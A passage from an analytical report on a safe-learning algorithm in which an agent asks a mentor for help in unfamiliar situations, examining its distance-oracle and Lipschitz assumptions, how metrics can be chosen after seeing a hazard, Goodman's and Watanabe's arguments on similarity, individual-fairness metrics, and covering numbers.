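The journal paper starts from a default learner, which can be any algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions well when mistakes are affordable. The algorithm puts a test of familiarity in front of it. Besides the number of steps T, the algorithm takes a threshold ε, and it keeps a list X, empty at first, of situations in which it found itself on unfamiliar ground and asked for help. Each step runs as follows:

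1. The agent observes the present situation x.
2. It gives the default learner a simulated history, in which every earlier proposal of the default learner counts as the action taken.
3. The default learner proposes an action a and decides whether it wants to see the mentor's action for its own training.
4. The agent looks up the entries in X whose recorded action is a, and finds the distance from x to the nearest of them. If there are none, the distance counts as infinite.
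5. If the distance is greater than ε, the agent queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and adds x and that action to X.
6. If the distance is at most ε, the agent takes action a. It also queries the mentor if the default learner wanted to see the answer, but it adds nothing to X.

In step 6 the agent takes action a even if the mentor's answer is different. The guarantee does not require the agent to use the answer immediately.

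The conference paper uses Hedge as its default learner, which gives each candidate rule a weight, lowers the weight of rules that disagree with the mentor, and picks a rule at random with probability proportional to its weight. After a training query, it switches to whichever rule best fits the mentor's answer. The familiarity test is the same.

The test protects the agent by limiting the loss from wrong proposals. Suppose the default learner proposes a wrong action a and the agent takes it. Step 4 must then have found an entry x′ within ε of x at which the mentor took a. By local generalization, a is worse at x than the mentor's action by at most L · ε. The total loss is therefore at most L · ε times the number of wrong proposals, which is small for a good default learner. With L = 5 and ε = 0.0001, twenty wrong proposals lower the sum of the payoffs by at most 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01.

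The number of queries takes more care because, as Plaut and colleagues warn, entries in X can be within ε of each other. Before a query, the agent compares x with the entries for the action it proposes. If the proposal is wrong, the agent records x under the mentor's action, possibly right beside another entry for that action. If the proposal is right, the new entry is more than ε from every earlier entry with the same action, and only a limited number of such entries can fit. So every query in step 5 follows either one of the few wrong proposals or one of a limited number of right ones.

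The distance appears only in step 4, and the argument uses only two facts about it: a wrong action that passes the test does little harm, and the test seldom rejects a correct proposal. Any test with these two properties would work, whether or not it measures a distance. Both properties are needed, because a test that rejected everything would be perfectly safe but make the agent query forever, while one that accepted everything would eliminate those queries but provide no protection.

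The algorithm also needs a lot of computation that is unrelated to distances. Hedge needs a finite list of rules that approximates the candidate class, and for a class of VC dimension d, the paper's bound on the length of the list is (41/ε)^d. For d = 2, one coordinate and 1,000 steps, the recommended ε is 0.01 and the bound is about 16.8 million rules. The time per step grows in proportion to the length of the list. Plaut and colleagues expect known techniques to reduce this computation, though in the journal paper they still give it as one reason the algorithm is not ready for practical use. More computing power would help with this, but an agent would still need the information from which to calculate the distance in step 4.

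### "Some" encoding and the nearest-neighbour oracle

In the conference paper, Plaut and colleagues point out that the algorithm uses the coordinates of a situation (the "encoding", in their terms) only through the minimum in step 4. It doesn't use L at all. They therefore remark that local generalization only needs to hold for some encoding. A paragraph later they add that the agent does need a nearest-neighbour distance oracle, which returns the minimum in step 4.

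The journal paper keeps the oracle in the corresponding passage but omits the sentence about existence. In its conclusion, Plaut and colleagues list the algorithm's reliance on computing distances perfectly as a limitation. They compare this to requiring a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they describe as a major open problem.

The existence of an embedding is a fact about the mentor and the hazard, while the possession of an oracle is a fact about the agent's equipment. The guarantee needs both for the same embedding. An agent that measures distances in one embedding gets no protection from the fact that local generalization holds in another. (The agent also needs the number of coordinates n, even if it knows nothing else about the embedding, because the recommended ε depends on n.)

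The formal theorems assume both, since they fix one embedding and give the agent the distances in it. An extreme embedding shows how much they depend on the oracle.

### An embedding made of the mentor's answers

The following construction is original to this report. As noted earlier, adding the mentor's action as an extra coordinate always secures local generalization. The construction sharpens that point by dropping every other coordinate.

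Let there be two actions, 0 and 1, and embed each situation as the mentor's action in it:

e(x) = π^m(x).

Each situation then lies at one of two points on a line. Local generalization holds with L = 1 for every mentor and every sequence of payoff functions, by the same argument as for the extra coordinate, but now in one dimension.

The existence of this embedding therefore rules nothing out, but the oracle for it is very informative. Every entry in X with action a is at the point a, so the distance in step 4 is |π^m(x) − a|, which is 0 when the proposal is right and 1 when it is wrong. Once X holds an entry for the proposed action, a test with any ε below 1 rejects exactly the wrong proposals. The agent then never takes a wrong action, so its regret is zero. A right proposal triggers a query only when X has no entry for that action yet, which happens at most once per action.

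The agent could do without even these queries. If it has asked the mentor once and recorded action 0, it can ask the oracle in each later situation for the distance to that entry. The distance is 0 if the mentor would take action 0 there and 1 if the mentor would take action 1. The oracle therefore replaces the mentor after a single mentor query, just as d_f replaced the risk function after a single observation of zero risk. This also works with more actions, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. L = 1 still works because different actions are still at least 1 apart, and the distance to an entry for action 0 is the number of the mentor's action.

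One might object that this embedding puts many different situations at the same point, while the formal model treats situations as distinct points. A small change removes the objection. Give each situation its own offset between 0 and 0.25, with no two offsets equal, and let

e(x) = π^m(x) + offset(x).

The journal paper assumes a countable set of situations, so each situation can have its own number. Situations where the mentor takes action 0 now lie at distinct points between 0 and 0.25, and those where the mentor takes action 1 lie at distinct points between 1 and 1.25. Two situations with different mentor actions are at least 0.75 apart, and since 1 = 4/3 × 0.75, local generalization holds with L = 4/3.

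On the dial, "run" is action 1 and "leave off" is action 0, and setting k has the offset k/4,000. Settings 399 and 400 are neighbours on the dial but almost one unit apart in the embedding, at 1.09975 and 0.1. Settings 1 and 1,000, at opposite ends of the dial, are only 0.24975 apart in the embedding.

With ε = 0.5, the test again accepts every right proposal and rejects every wrong one once X has an entry for the proposed action. The journal paper recommends a smaller threshold for long runs, 1/√T in one dimension. For a run of 10,000 steps that is 0.01, and the test then also rejects some right proposals, because the offsets spread out the situations that share an action. But at most 25 points can lie in a stretch of length 0.25 with gaps greater than 0.01, so these rejections lead to no more than 50 queries in 10,000 steps. Every wrong proposal is still at least 0.75 from the nearest entry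 for the proposed action, so the test rejects it.

The other conditions of the guarantee still hold after the change of embedding. Giving the situations new coordinates doesn't change which patterns of answers the candidate rules can produce, so the VC and Littlestone dimensions stay the same. The journal paper measures the randomness of arriving situations against any fixed baseline distribution, which we can carry over to the new points. In the larger problem, which includes rewards, the paper also imposes local generalization on the probabilities of what happens next. It measures differences between them by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance is also at most 1, so the same embedding and constant work.

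### The theorem that learning fails without local generalization

The impossibility result of Plaut and colleagues, described near the beginning, seems to show how much local generalization contributes. It covers every agent that queries at a vanishing rate, even if the mentor's rule comes from a very simple class. The result is Theorem E.2 in one version of the conference paper and E.3 in another, and the journal paper cites it as E.2.

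The proof places the situations on the line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into equal sections. The mentor takes action 1 in one secret section and action 0 everywhere else. The payoff is 1 for the mentor's action and 0 for the other, so a single mistake is fatal. Situations arrive uniformly at random. There are far more sections than queries, and far more steps than sections.

Suppose the agent has a million steps and 100 queries, and there are 10,000 sections. About a hundred situations will fall in the secret section, so the agent is practically certain to meet it. A query in any other section shows only that the secret section is elsewhere, so 100 queries find it with a probability of at most 1 in 100. If they don't find it, always taking action 0 in the unqueried sections is fatal as soon as a situation falls in the secret one. Taking action 1 in an unqueried section is also fatal, unless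 that section happens to be the secret one, which has a probability of about 1 in 9,900. The agent therefore has about a 1 in 100 chance of surviving. As the run grows longer and the rate of querying falls, that chance shrinks to zero.

Under the ordinary distance on the line, this environment does violate local generalization. Two situations on either side of the secret section's edge can be arbitrarily close, yet swapping the mentor's actions between them causes a loss of 1, so no constant L is large enough.

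Yet the same environment satisfies local generalization under the mentor-action embedding, with L = 1, or with L = 4/3 if every situation must have its own point. It therefore meets the condition that some encoding exists. That condition is not enough for the algorithm to succeed, because the theorem proves that every algorithm fails in this environment. The agent in the theorem sees only positions on the line and has no oracle for the other embedding, so the theorem does not contradict the algorithm's guarantee.

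With that oracle, the agent needs one query. It records the mentor's action in the first situation it meets, then uses each later situation's distance from the first to work out the mentor's action there, without a mistake for a million steps. The oracle doesn't change the mentor, the payoffs, the stream of situations or whether the existence claim is true. Since the agent never observes payoffs, it can learn only from the situations, the mentor's answers and the distances. The situations arrive at random whatever the secret is, and a hundred answers are too few to find it, so the remaining information comes from the oracle's distances.

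The same oracle would overturn another negative result in the conference paper. There, local generalization holds under the ordinary distance, but the mentor's rule may switch between the two actions arbitrarily often along the line. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret then grows without limit in the worst case if the agent queries at a vanishing rate. With the mentor-action oracle, the agent would again have zero regret after one query. The oracle therefore provides more than local generalization under the ordinary distance does, but merely stating that "some encoding" exists does not distinguish the two.

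### Is it easier to recognise the unfamiliar?

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable encoding may be hard to construct. They argue that the agent only has to notice when a situation is unlike those it has asked about, not construct the encoding itself, and that this task, though "far from trivial", is more tractable.

An encoding assigns coordinates to every situation, whereas the oracle returns a single number and compares the present situation only with recorded ones that share the proposed action. This comparison doesn't need coordinates, and the journal paper remarks that a general metric space would also do. People often make such comparisons without coordinates. For example, a radiologist can see that an X-ray is unlike any earlier one without being able to list the measurements that make it different.

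Safety also doesn't require an encoding with perfectly accurate distances. Suppose that local generalization holds under some distance and the device always returns that distance or a larger number. Whenever the device returns at most ε, the true distance is also at most ε, so the bound of L · ε on the harm from a mistake still holds. Overstating distances only makes the agent ask more queries. A designer who is unsure can therefore build a device that errs towards treating things as unfamiliar.

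Errors in the other direction are more serious. If the device understates distances by up to η, the loss from a wrong action can reach L · (ε + η). The guarantee in the papers comes from shrinking ε as the run gets longer, but a fixed η does not shrink. Outright misses are worse still. Suppose the default learner makes 200 fatal proposals during a run, and the device misses each one independently with probability 0.01. The agent then survives the run with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

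The weak point of the reply is the word "unfamiliar". A device that recognises unfamiliar situations helps only if it uses a distance for which local generalization holds. If the risk jumps at some threshold, as in the paper's X-ray example, the device has to classify a case just above the threshold as unfamiliar even though the agent has seen hundreds of cases just below it. Nothing in the case's appearance would prompt this, so whoever builds the device has to know about the jump or something correlated with it. Recognising unfamiliar situations is easier than building an encoding when dangerous differences are also conspicuous. Under the mentor-action embedding, it is exactly as hard as predicting the mentor.

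The machine that is fatal at settings 400 to 410 shows the range. The engineer's distance in the table, built earlier from knowledge of the gears, is five times the dial distance between settings in the same gear and 1 between settings in different gears. Each row uses the ε for which L · ε = 0.05.

| Distance | L | ε | Does local generalization hold? | What the agent needs in order to compute it | Fatal settings where the test can accept "run" | Right proposals that trigger a query, at most |
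|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial distance | 5 | 0.01 | No | The marks on the dial | 11 | 92 |
| Dial distance | 1,000 | 0.00005 | Yes | The marks on the dial | 0 | 1,000 |
| Engineer's distance | 1 | 0.05 | Yes | The marks and the gear changes | 0 | 92 |
| Mentor-action embedding | 1 | 0.05 | Yes | The mentor's action in every situation | 0 | 2 |

With the dial distance and L = 5, the agent can compute everything it needs, but the test can still let it destroy the machine. Every fatal setting lies within ten settings of a harmless one, so an entry for "run" at setting 399 or 411 can make "run" look familiar anywhere in the fatal band. Raising L to 1,000 makes the assumption true, but the agent must then query every setting separately, as before. The mentor-action embedding has by far the lowest count in the last column, for the same reason that d_f needed the fewest queries earlier.

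The engineer's distance requires no more queries than the dial distance in this count, and it eliminates all eleven dangerous acceptances. To use it, the agent must determine which gear a setting belongs to, but it doesn't need to know what the mentor would do there. Anyone who claims a nearest-neighbour oracle for a real system should be able to describe such a procedure, including its inputs, how it computes a distance for a situation nobody has asked about, and why local generalization holds for the distances it returns.

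## Was the metric chosen independently of the hazard?

An engineer can explain exactly how a device computes its distances even if they chose those distances because of where the accidents happened. The explanation shows that the agent can use the metric, but whether the Lipschitz assumption is informative also depends on what the engineer knew about the hazard when choosing the metric.

### The order of moves

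An author specifies the metric in advance by fixing d and a constant L before knowing the risk function. A safety proof must then show that the agent stays safe under every risk function that is Lipschitz with constant L under d. Such a proof is worth something because the choice of d did not depend on the hazard. If the author knows the risk function f first, they can choose a metric d_f to fit it, as shown earlier. This works for every f, so the Lipschitz assumption then rules out no risk function.

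The theorems in the journal paper by Plaut and colleagues fix the embedding first, and their bounds then hold for all payoffs that satisfy local generalization under it.

A remark after the main bound says that the bound holds even if the payoffs are chosen after the agent has run for all T steps, and are the worst admissible ones. The agent never observes payoffs, so they do not affect the situations it meets or the actions it takes. The bound still holds because each wrong proposal that passes the familiarity test causes a loss of at most L · ε, and the number of wrong proposals does not depend on the payoffs.

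The author may not choose the metric after seeing the hazard, because the agent used the metric at every step to decide whether to ask for help. Suppose the agent measured distance by the marks on the dial, recorded "run" at setting 399, then ran the machine at setting 400 and destroyed it. The author can easily find a metric afterwards that puts 399 far from 400 and makes local generalization true. But the agent did not use that metric, so it did not ask for help at 400, and the theorem does not cover what it did.

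### What hindsight costs

Few authors choose from all possible metrics after seeing the whole hazard. More often they have several candidates d₁, …, d_m and settle on one after seeing part of it. What they have really assumed is that the risk is Lipschitz under at least one candidate. An author in this position can switch to the largest candidate distance for each pair,

D(x, y) = max of d₁(x, y), …, d_m(x, y),

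because a risk function that is Lipschitz under any candidate is also Lipschitz under D, with the same constant. The price is a weaker assumption, and it can be high.

Suppose an engineer knows that risk changes by at most 0.005 from one setting to the next, except at a single gear change, where it may jump by any amount. If the manual gives the location of the gear change, 48 or 49 queries are enough to certify the whole dial at a tolerance of 0.05, provided that they all find zero risk. If the engineer may choose the location afterwards, there are 999 candidates, one for each gap between neighbouring settings. For any two settings, some candidate puts the gear change between them and sets their distance at 1. D is then the discrete metric, under which each query can certify only the setting queried.

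The engineer can do better by reasoning directly from the list of candidates. A setting between two queried ones can have the gear change on only one side, so the query on the other side still limits its risk. Since nobody knows which side that is, both queries have to be within ten settings of it. The engineer can meet this requirement with 92 queries, at settings 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 991, and at 1,000. An engineer who places the gear change after the fact and claims that 48 queries were enough has left out about half of the queries needed.

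### The 3 mm spot

The earlier comparison of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray comes from Plaut and colleagues, who also consider a risk that rises abruptly above 3 mm. In that case, local generalization may fail if the encoding treats size as a single coordinate. They answer that a more nuanced encoding would not count the two spots as similar.

Some invented numbers show how such an encoding works. Suppose that leaving a spot alone leads to an untreatable cancer with probability 0.01 if the spot measures up to 3 mm, and with probability 0.30 if it is larger. For two spots measuring 3 mm and 3.1 mm, a designer who measures distance in millimetres and assumes L = 0.1 permits the probabilities to differ by at most 0.01, but they actually differ by 0.29. Now give every spot a second coordinate, which is 0 up to 3 mm and 2.9 above. The two spots are then slightly more than 2.9 apart, so the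 permitted difference is slightly more than 0.29 and the assumption is true.

Whether this is legitimate depends on where the designer got the figure of 3 mm. If anatomists had already established that a growth in this tissue breaks through the surrounding membrane at 3 mm, and that cells spread more easily from then on, the designer could have written down the second coordinate before seeing any patient's outcome. The physiology also has other testable consequences. There should be no jump at 4 mm, and if a patient's membrane gives way at 2.5 mm, the jump should come there.

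Now suppose the designer started with size alone and added the coordinate only after several patients with spots just over 3 mm died when the system left them untreated. The final encoding is the same as before, but if the patients who died had had spots just over 4 mm, the designer would have put the step at 4 mm. The deaths are therefore no evidence for the encoding, and the system had no guarantee when those patients died.

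The repaired metric may still be useful for later patients. Once the designer has fixed it in writing, it rules out a jump at 4 mm just as the anatomists' version does, and new cases can refute it. Revising a hypothesis after a failed experiment and then testing the revision is accepted scientific practice. But with catastrophes the failed experiment is a death or a wrecked machine, and a designer who repairs the metric after each one had no valid guarantee when it happened.

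Plaut and colleagues do not say which of these histories they have in mind. Their answer would work equally well for a jump at 4 mm or for jumps at both sizes, so it supports only the claim that a suitable encoding exists. Anyone applying their theorem to a real scanner has to specify the encoding before knowing where the jumps are.

### Moving the hazard

We can test whether a metric in a paper or safety argument was chosen independently of the hazard by asking whether the author would have chosen the same one if the hazard had been somewhere else. This means repeating the steps that led the author to the metric, but with the hazard in a different place. If the metric changes, the author used information about the hazard to build it.

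If the machine that is fatal at settings 400 to 410 were instead fatal at 600 to 610, the marks on the dial would stay where they are. The engineer's distance, based on the gear changes in the manual, would also stay the same, although it would now support a false assumption, since no gear change separates 599 from 600. But someone who had put breaks at 400 and 410 because investigators found the wreckage there would now put them at 600 and 610. The embedding made of the mentor's answers would also change, because the mentor would now leave the machine off at different settings.

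The imagined move has to stay within the author's class F of risk functions that might be true. The engineer chose a distance based on gears because this kind of failure depends on the gear, and would have chosen another distance if the danger had come from dust in the bearings. This doesn't disqualify the metric, because general knowledge about the hazard may shape it. The choice must not depend on knowing which function in F is the true one, so the metric d passes if the author would have chosen the same d for every f in F.

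The date on a document is useful evidence that a metric was chosen independently of the hazard, but not proof. Someone who wrote down a metric before the machine was ever switched on may have read the accident reports on an identical machine. Conversely, a metric that first appears after an accident can still be independent if anyone working from the manual would have arrived at it. Independence is harder to judge when the manual also lists belt positions, oil pressures and bearing loads. After an accident at setting 400, an engineer can search these lists for a quantity that happens to change near 400. That choice depends on the hazard even though each list is independent of it. As before, when there are several candidate metrics, the safe course is to use the largest of their distances.

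The discrete metric passes too, so a metric that passes still has to exclude some risk functions.

### Goodman's objection to similarity

The engineer with the manual faces a problem that philosophers know well, which is that any two things are alike in some respect. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic statement of it in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), where he considers three definitions. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything. If they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. If similarity depends on how many properties they share, every pair is equally similar, for a reason that Watanabe's theorem makes precise.

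Goodman objects to counting only the important properties because importance varies with the context and with the person judging. At an airport check-in, a bystander compares suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. In his other example, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds bright red liquid, so the first two look most alike. But the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye, so a thirsty person would judge the first and third to be more similar.

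Someone who knows about the acid can say that the first and third glasses are alike in being safe to drink. Goodman objects that the word "similar" then adds nothing, since "similar in being safe to drink" means only that both are safe to drink. He concludes that similarity tends either to vanish under analysis or "to require for its explanation just what it purports to explain." A Lipschitz assumption under d_f has this second fault, because it uses similarity to explain why two situations have the same risk when d_f defines their similarity by that risk.

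Goodman applies the same objection to prediction. If some measurements lie on a straight line, the next point might continue the line, but wherever it falls, some curve will pass through it and all the earlier points. So the future will resemble the past in some way, and the difficulty is to say which. His best-known example is the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date has been both green and grue. An emerald first examined after that date could resemble the earlier ones by being green or by being grue, which would now make it blue.

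We can do the same with the dial by giving each setting a number g, which equals the ordinary number until New Year and 1,001 minus the ordinary number afterwards. Suppose an operator finds zero risk at settings 1 to 300 in December. In January, these results certify settings 1 to 300 if distance depends on the ordinary number, but settings 701 to 1,000 if it depends on g. Both metrics fit all the evidence. We can't reject g just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who had grown up with g would define the ordinary number as g until New Year and 1,001 minus g afterwards.

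The distance based on g also passes the test of moving the hazard, since its definition doesn't depend on where the danger lies. So specifying the metric in advance stops an author from fitting it to the hazard, but not from choosing a foolish metric. The operator still needs a reason to think that the danger follows the marks on the dial, such as knowing that the dial sets the motor's speed and that the motor works the same way in January.

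### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist and philosopher Satosi Watanabe proved the point about counting properties as a theorem in the 1960s. He called it the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans if similarity means the number of shared properties.

The proof counts the predicates that two objects share. If we treat each possible predicate as the set of objects it is true of, there are 2ⁿ predicates for n objects. A predicate true of two given objects must include both and may include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. Another 2ⁿ⁻² are true of only the first object, and the same number are true of only the second. With three birds, there are eight predicates, and every pair shares two: the one true of just that pair and the one true of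 all three. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, works out the resulting degree of resemblance. Exactly a third of the predicates true of at least one of the two objects are true of both.

Any two of the 1,000 dial settings differ on exactly half of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible predicates. A distance that counts these differences, giving every predicate equal weight, is therefore the same for every pair. This makes it a constant multiple of the discrete metric, so the Lipschitz assumption is vacuous. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proves a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and the grue emerald.

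To get any other distance of this kind, one has to give the predicates different weights. Let the distance between two settings be the total weight of the predicates that are true of one and false of the other. This is always a pseudometric, since a predicate that separates x from z must separate x from y or y from z. The choice of weights produces several distances already discussed:

- Equal weight on every predicate gives the discrete metric, up to scale.
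- A weight of 0.005 on each of the 999 predicates "is above setting k", and 0 on the rest, gives five times the dial distance.
- A weight of 1 on the predicate "is fatal", and 0 on the rest, gives d_f for a hazard that is either certain or absent.

An author who defends this kind of metric has to explain how they chose its weights without looking at the hazard.

### Natural kinds and weights

Philosophers have mostly replied to Goodman by saying that some properties objectively matter more than others. Quine (1969), for example, argues that we expect the next emerald to be green because green emeralds form a kind, and the predicates that support predictions are those true of all and only the members of a kind. But he adds that a general notion of similarity, or of kind, has dubious scientific standing.

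In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine explains why people's sense of similarity works as well as it does. Natural selection presumably favoured animals whose sense of similarity matched the regularities around them. He adds that as sciences mature, their theories supply new standards of similarity that depart from this inherited sense. The evolutionary explanation gives a safety engineer little help, since our ancestors never had to judge X-rays or gearboxes. The imagined anatomists made the scientific kind of change when they judged similarity by the state of a membrane instead of the look of a spot.

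On a stricter version, only some predicates correspond to real properties, and the count should leave out the rest. Blumson shows that it is difficult to choose which to leave out. If we drop only the predicates that are true of nothing, every pair of objects still shares the same number of predicates, and the degree of resemblance is still a third. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed a more selective rule. If a and b are properties and something has both, then "a and b" is also a property, but "a or b" never is, unless a and b are the same. Now suppose that some object has two properties a and b, so that "a and b" is a property too. Since a is logically equivalent to "a, or both a and b", which joins two properties by "or", a must be the same property as "a and b". By the same reasoning, b is also the same as "a and b", so a and b are one property. Every object therefore has at most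 one property, different objects have none in common, and all pairs are again equally dissimilar.

Blumson prefers to give properties weights, which Goodman would read as degrees of importance to somebody and the philosopher David Lewis as degrees of naturalness in the world. Blumson gives some logical rules for these weights. For example, "red or orange" may have more weight than "yellow or purple", even when "red" has the same weight as "yellow" and "orange" the same as "purple". His rules avoid the ugly duckling result when there are finitely many properties, though he admits that difficulties remain when there are infinitely many. But the rules leave most of the weights open and allow "is fatal" to have the greatest weight, so they can't replace the test of moving the hazard.

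Psychologists map colours or musical pitches by asking people to compare them under controlled conditions. Goodman concedes that if several methods yield closely matching maps, nearness on the map is a standard measure of similarity for those conditions. He adds that the psychologists create this measure rather than discover one that already existed. Such a measure would be acceptable for a Lipschitz assumption, because the metric only has to come from a procedure that takes no account of the hazard. It would still have to be shown that the risk is Lipschitz under that metric.

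### Individual fairness: a metric from outside

Fairness researchers in computer science met the same problem and left the choice of metric to an outsider. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines what others now call individual fairness, the principle that an institution should treat similar people similarly, and formalizes it as a Lipschitz condition. A classifier assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes, such as getting a loan or not. For any two people x and y, M(x) and M(y) may differ by at most the distance d(x, y). If two applicants are 0.1 apart and a bank approves one with probability 0.7, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

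A bank that chose the metric itself could keep any lending policy it liked by defining the distance between two applicants as the difference between its own approval probabilities for them. This is how d_f was constructed. To avoid this, Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to debate. The company, which they call the vendor and do not trust, decides only its objective. An algorithm then finds the classifier that best serves that objective while satisfying the Lipschitz condition.

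Dwork and colleagues give an example that parallels the test of moving the hazard. They imagine a metric that expresses which people have similar creditworthiness. One advertiser may want to reach people with good credit and another people with bad credit, but both must use the same metric. If the metric changed to suit each advertiser, it would not constrain either of them.

Dwork and colleagues also point out that their definition generalizes differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. In differential privacy, the distance between two databases is a constant times the number of entries in which they differ, so nobody has to judge what is similar to what. Metrics for people are much harder to agree on, and Dwork and colleagues call access to the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. In practice, they expect the metric to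 be society's best current approximation, which society would keep refining.

Critics have focused on this point. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of a company with two vacancies and three eligible applicants. One has a bachelor's degree and a year of relevant experience, and another a master's degree and a year of experience. Is the first closer to the second than to the third, and if so, by how much? The paper concludes that the approach does not suit areas without a trustworthy metric. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) objects that what counts as similar in one context may not in another, and that the people who set the policy have to define the metric, which is difficult.

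A safety engineer who borrows this arrangement can have an outsider choose the metric independently of the hazard, but the Lipschitz assumption may still be false. The fairness condition is a rule for the classifier, and the vendor can always obey it, if necessary by giving everyone the same chance. When a regulator says that two applicants are similar, he is partly deciding what fairness will require. The assumption about catastrophe is a claim about the world, so a regulator who says that two dial settings are similar may simply be wrong.

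### When nobody can write the metric down

Later work on fairness tried to do without a complete written metric. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, let the learning algorithm query the distance between two people a limited number of times. The algorithm is guaranteed to treat similar groups similarly, for a specified collection of groups, but not every pair of similar individuals. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), which calls the need for a metric the most significant barrier to using the definition, relies on a fair-minded human arbiter. It approximates the arbiter's metric using people's distances from a few representative individuals, and extends the result to people the arbiter has not seen.

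Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, ask even less of the human. Their regulator "knows unfairness when he sees it" and points out violations but cannot quantify them. They assume that the hidden metric is a Mahalanobis distance, which is ordinary distance after stretching and rotating the coordinates. Over T rounds, the number of violations their algorithm commits grows only with the logarithm of T, and its regret relative to the best fair policy grows with the square root of T. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) drops the assumption about the metric's form and still keeps both regret and the number of violations growing more slowly than T.

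In the work of Gillen and colleagues, the metric is fixed before the algorithm starts, although only the regulator's reactions reveal it. If regulators decided what counts as similar after seeing each decision, there would be no fixed metric for the algorithm to learn. But the algorithm learns from its violations. Their number grows logarithmically with the number of decisions, and the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. Even that many violations would be unacceptable if each were a catastrophe, because a crash can't be undone the way a bank can reconsider an unfair loan decision. For irreparable errors, Plaut and colleagues instead give the agent exact distances and a mentor it can ask before acting.

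Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, treat unknown fairness metrics as one case of a general problem, in which the learner must obey a constraint it does not know. With high probability, their algorithm never breaks the constraint. It must be given a class F that contains the true constraint and a set of actions that are safe under every constraint in F. After each round, it receives a noisy signal about the constraint, discards the members of F that fit the signals badly, and then takes only actions that all the remaining members permit. Choosing F plays the same role here as choosing the metric does in a Lipschitz assumption. If F leaves out the true constraint, the algorithm may treat a forbidden action as safe.

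## How strong a claim does the fixed metric make?

With a metric chosen without looking at the hazard and a constant L, the Lipschitz assumption makes a definite claim about the world, but the claim may be weak. The covering number measures its strength. This is the smallest number of balls of radius τ/L that cover the space, where τ is again the risk that people will tolerate. If the number is small, the claim is strong and a few observations can certify every situation. As the number grows, the claim weakens and much more supervision is needed.

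### Counting balls

Queries at the centres of a cover certify every situation if they all find zero risk, as the 48 queries did on the dial. No smaller number of queries can do it, because a spike like the one used earlier would fit between them. If some situation x lies at a distance r greater than τ/L from the nearest query, the function

g(y) = min(1, max(0, L · (r − d(x, y))))

is Lipschitz with constant L, zero at every queried situation and greater than τ at x. The covering number at radius τ/L is therefore exactly the number of queries the operator needs when all of them find zero risk.

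Spikes like g also show how much the assumption permits. With L = 5, the risk can fall from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.2 on the dial. Settings 1, 201, 401, 601 and 801 are 0.2 apart, so a spike at one of them is zero at the other four. The assumption therefore permits all 32 combinations of harmless and fatal at these five settings. Five is the maximum, because no six settings on the dial are all at least 0.2 apart. With L = 1,000, the assumption permits every combination at all 1,000 settings, so it excludes nothing.

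If the machine instead has ten dials, and the distance between two settings is the largest of the ten dial differences, then with the same L = 5 there are 5¹⁰ settings, almost ten million, whose risks can vary independently. The covering number at a tolerance of 0.05 is 48¹⁰, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁶. Making that many queries at one per second would take about two billion years.

The same growth appears in any n-dimensional unit cube. Cutting each side into pieces of length 2ε produces (1/(2ε))ⁿ small cubes, and each is a ball of radius ε if distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. Under Euclidean distance the balls are round, which changes the count by a factor that depends on n but hardly on ε. Either way, the covering number is on the order of (1/ε)ⁿ, and halving the radius multiplies it by about 2ⁿ. Since the radius is τ/L, the covering number grows as (L/τ)ⁿ. In ten dimensions,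 justifying an L half as large reduces the number of queries the operator needs by a factor of about a thousand.

The n that matters can be smaller than the number of coordinates. Kleinberg and Slivkins (2008), in *Sharp Dichotomies for Regret Minimization in Metric Spaces*, use the covering dimension, which is the power of 1/ε at which the covering number grows as ε shrinks. A solid cube with 768 coordinates has covering dimension 768, but if all the situations lie along a curve of finite length inside it, they have covering dimension 1. An author who relies on the lower figure is also claiming that no situation will ever leave the curve.

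In some spaces the covering number grows faster than any power of 1/ε. Suppose each situation is a probability distribution, such as a belief about where on the dial a fault lies, and the distance between two beliefs is the average distance probability must move to turn one into the other. Kleinberg and Slivkins show that the covering number then grows exponentially, with its logarithm roughly proportional to 1/ε.

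### When no finite number of balls is enough

Kleinberg and Slivkins also determine which metrics allow any learning. In the Lipschitz bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks an option and sees its payoff. In the Lipschitz experts problem, the agent sees the payoffs of all the options after each pick. Payoffs vary at random, but each option's average payoff stays the same, and these averages are Lipschitz with constant 1 under a known metric. The problem is intractable if no algorithm can guarantee that average regret falls to zero.

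They prove that both problems are intractable exactly when the completion of the metric space is not compact. Completing a space means adding the limit points it lacks, such as adding 0 and 1 to the set of numbers strictly between them. The completed space is compact exactly when the covering number of the original space is finite at every radius.

If every covering number is finite, an agent can try the centre of each ball in a cover, stay with the best one for a while, and then repeat with smaller balls. For the converse, if no finite number of balls of some radius covers the space, then the space contains infinitely many balls that don't overlap. The proof sorts these balls into larger and larger groups and adds a small bump to the payoff in each ball. In an ordinary ball, a coin toss in each round decides whether the bump points up or down, so it averages zero. In one special ball per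 group, the bump always points up.

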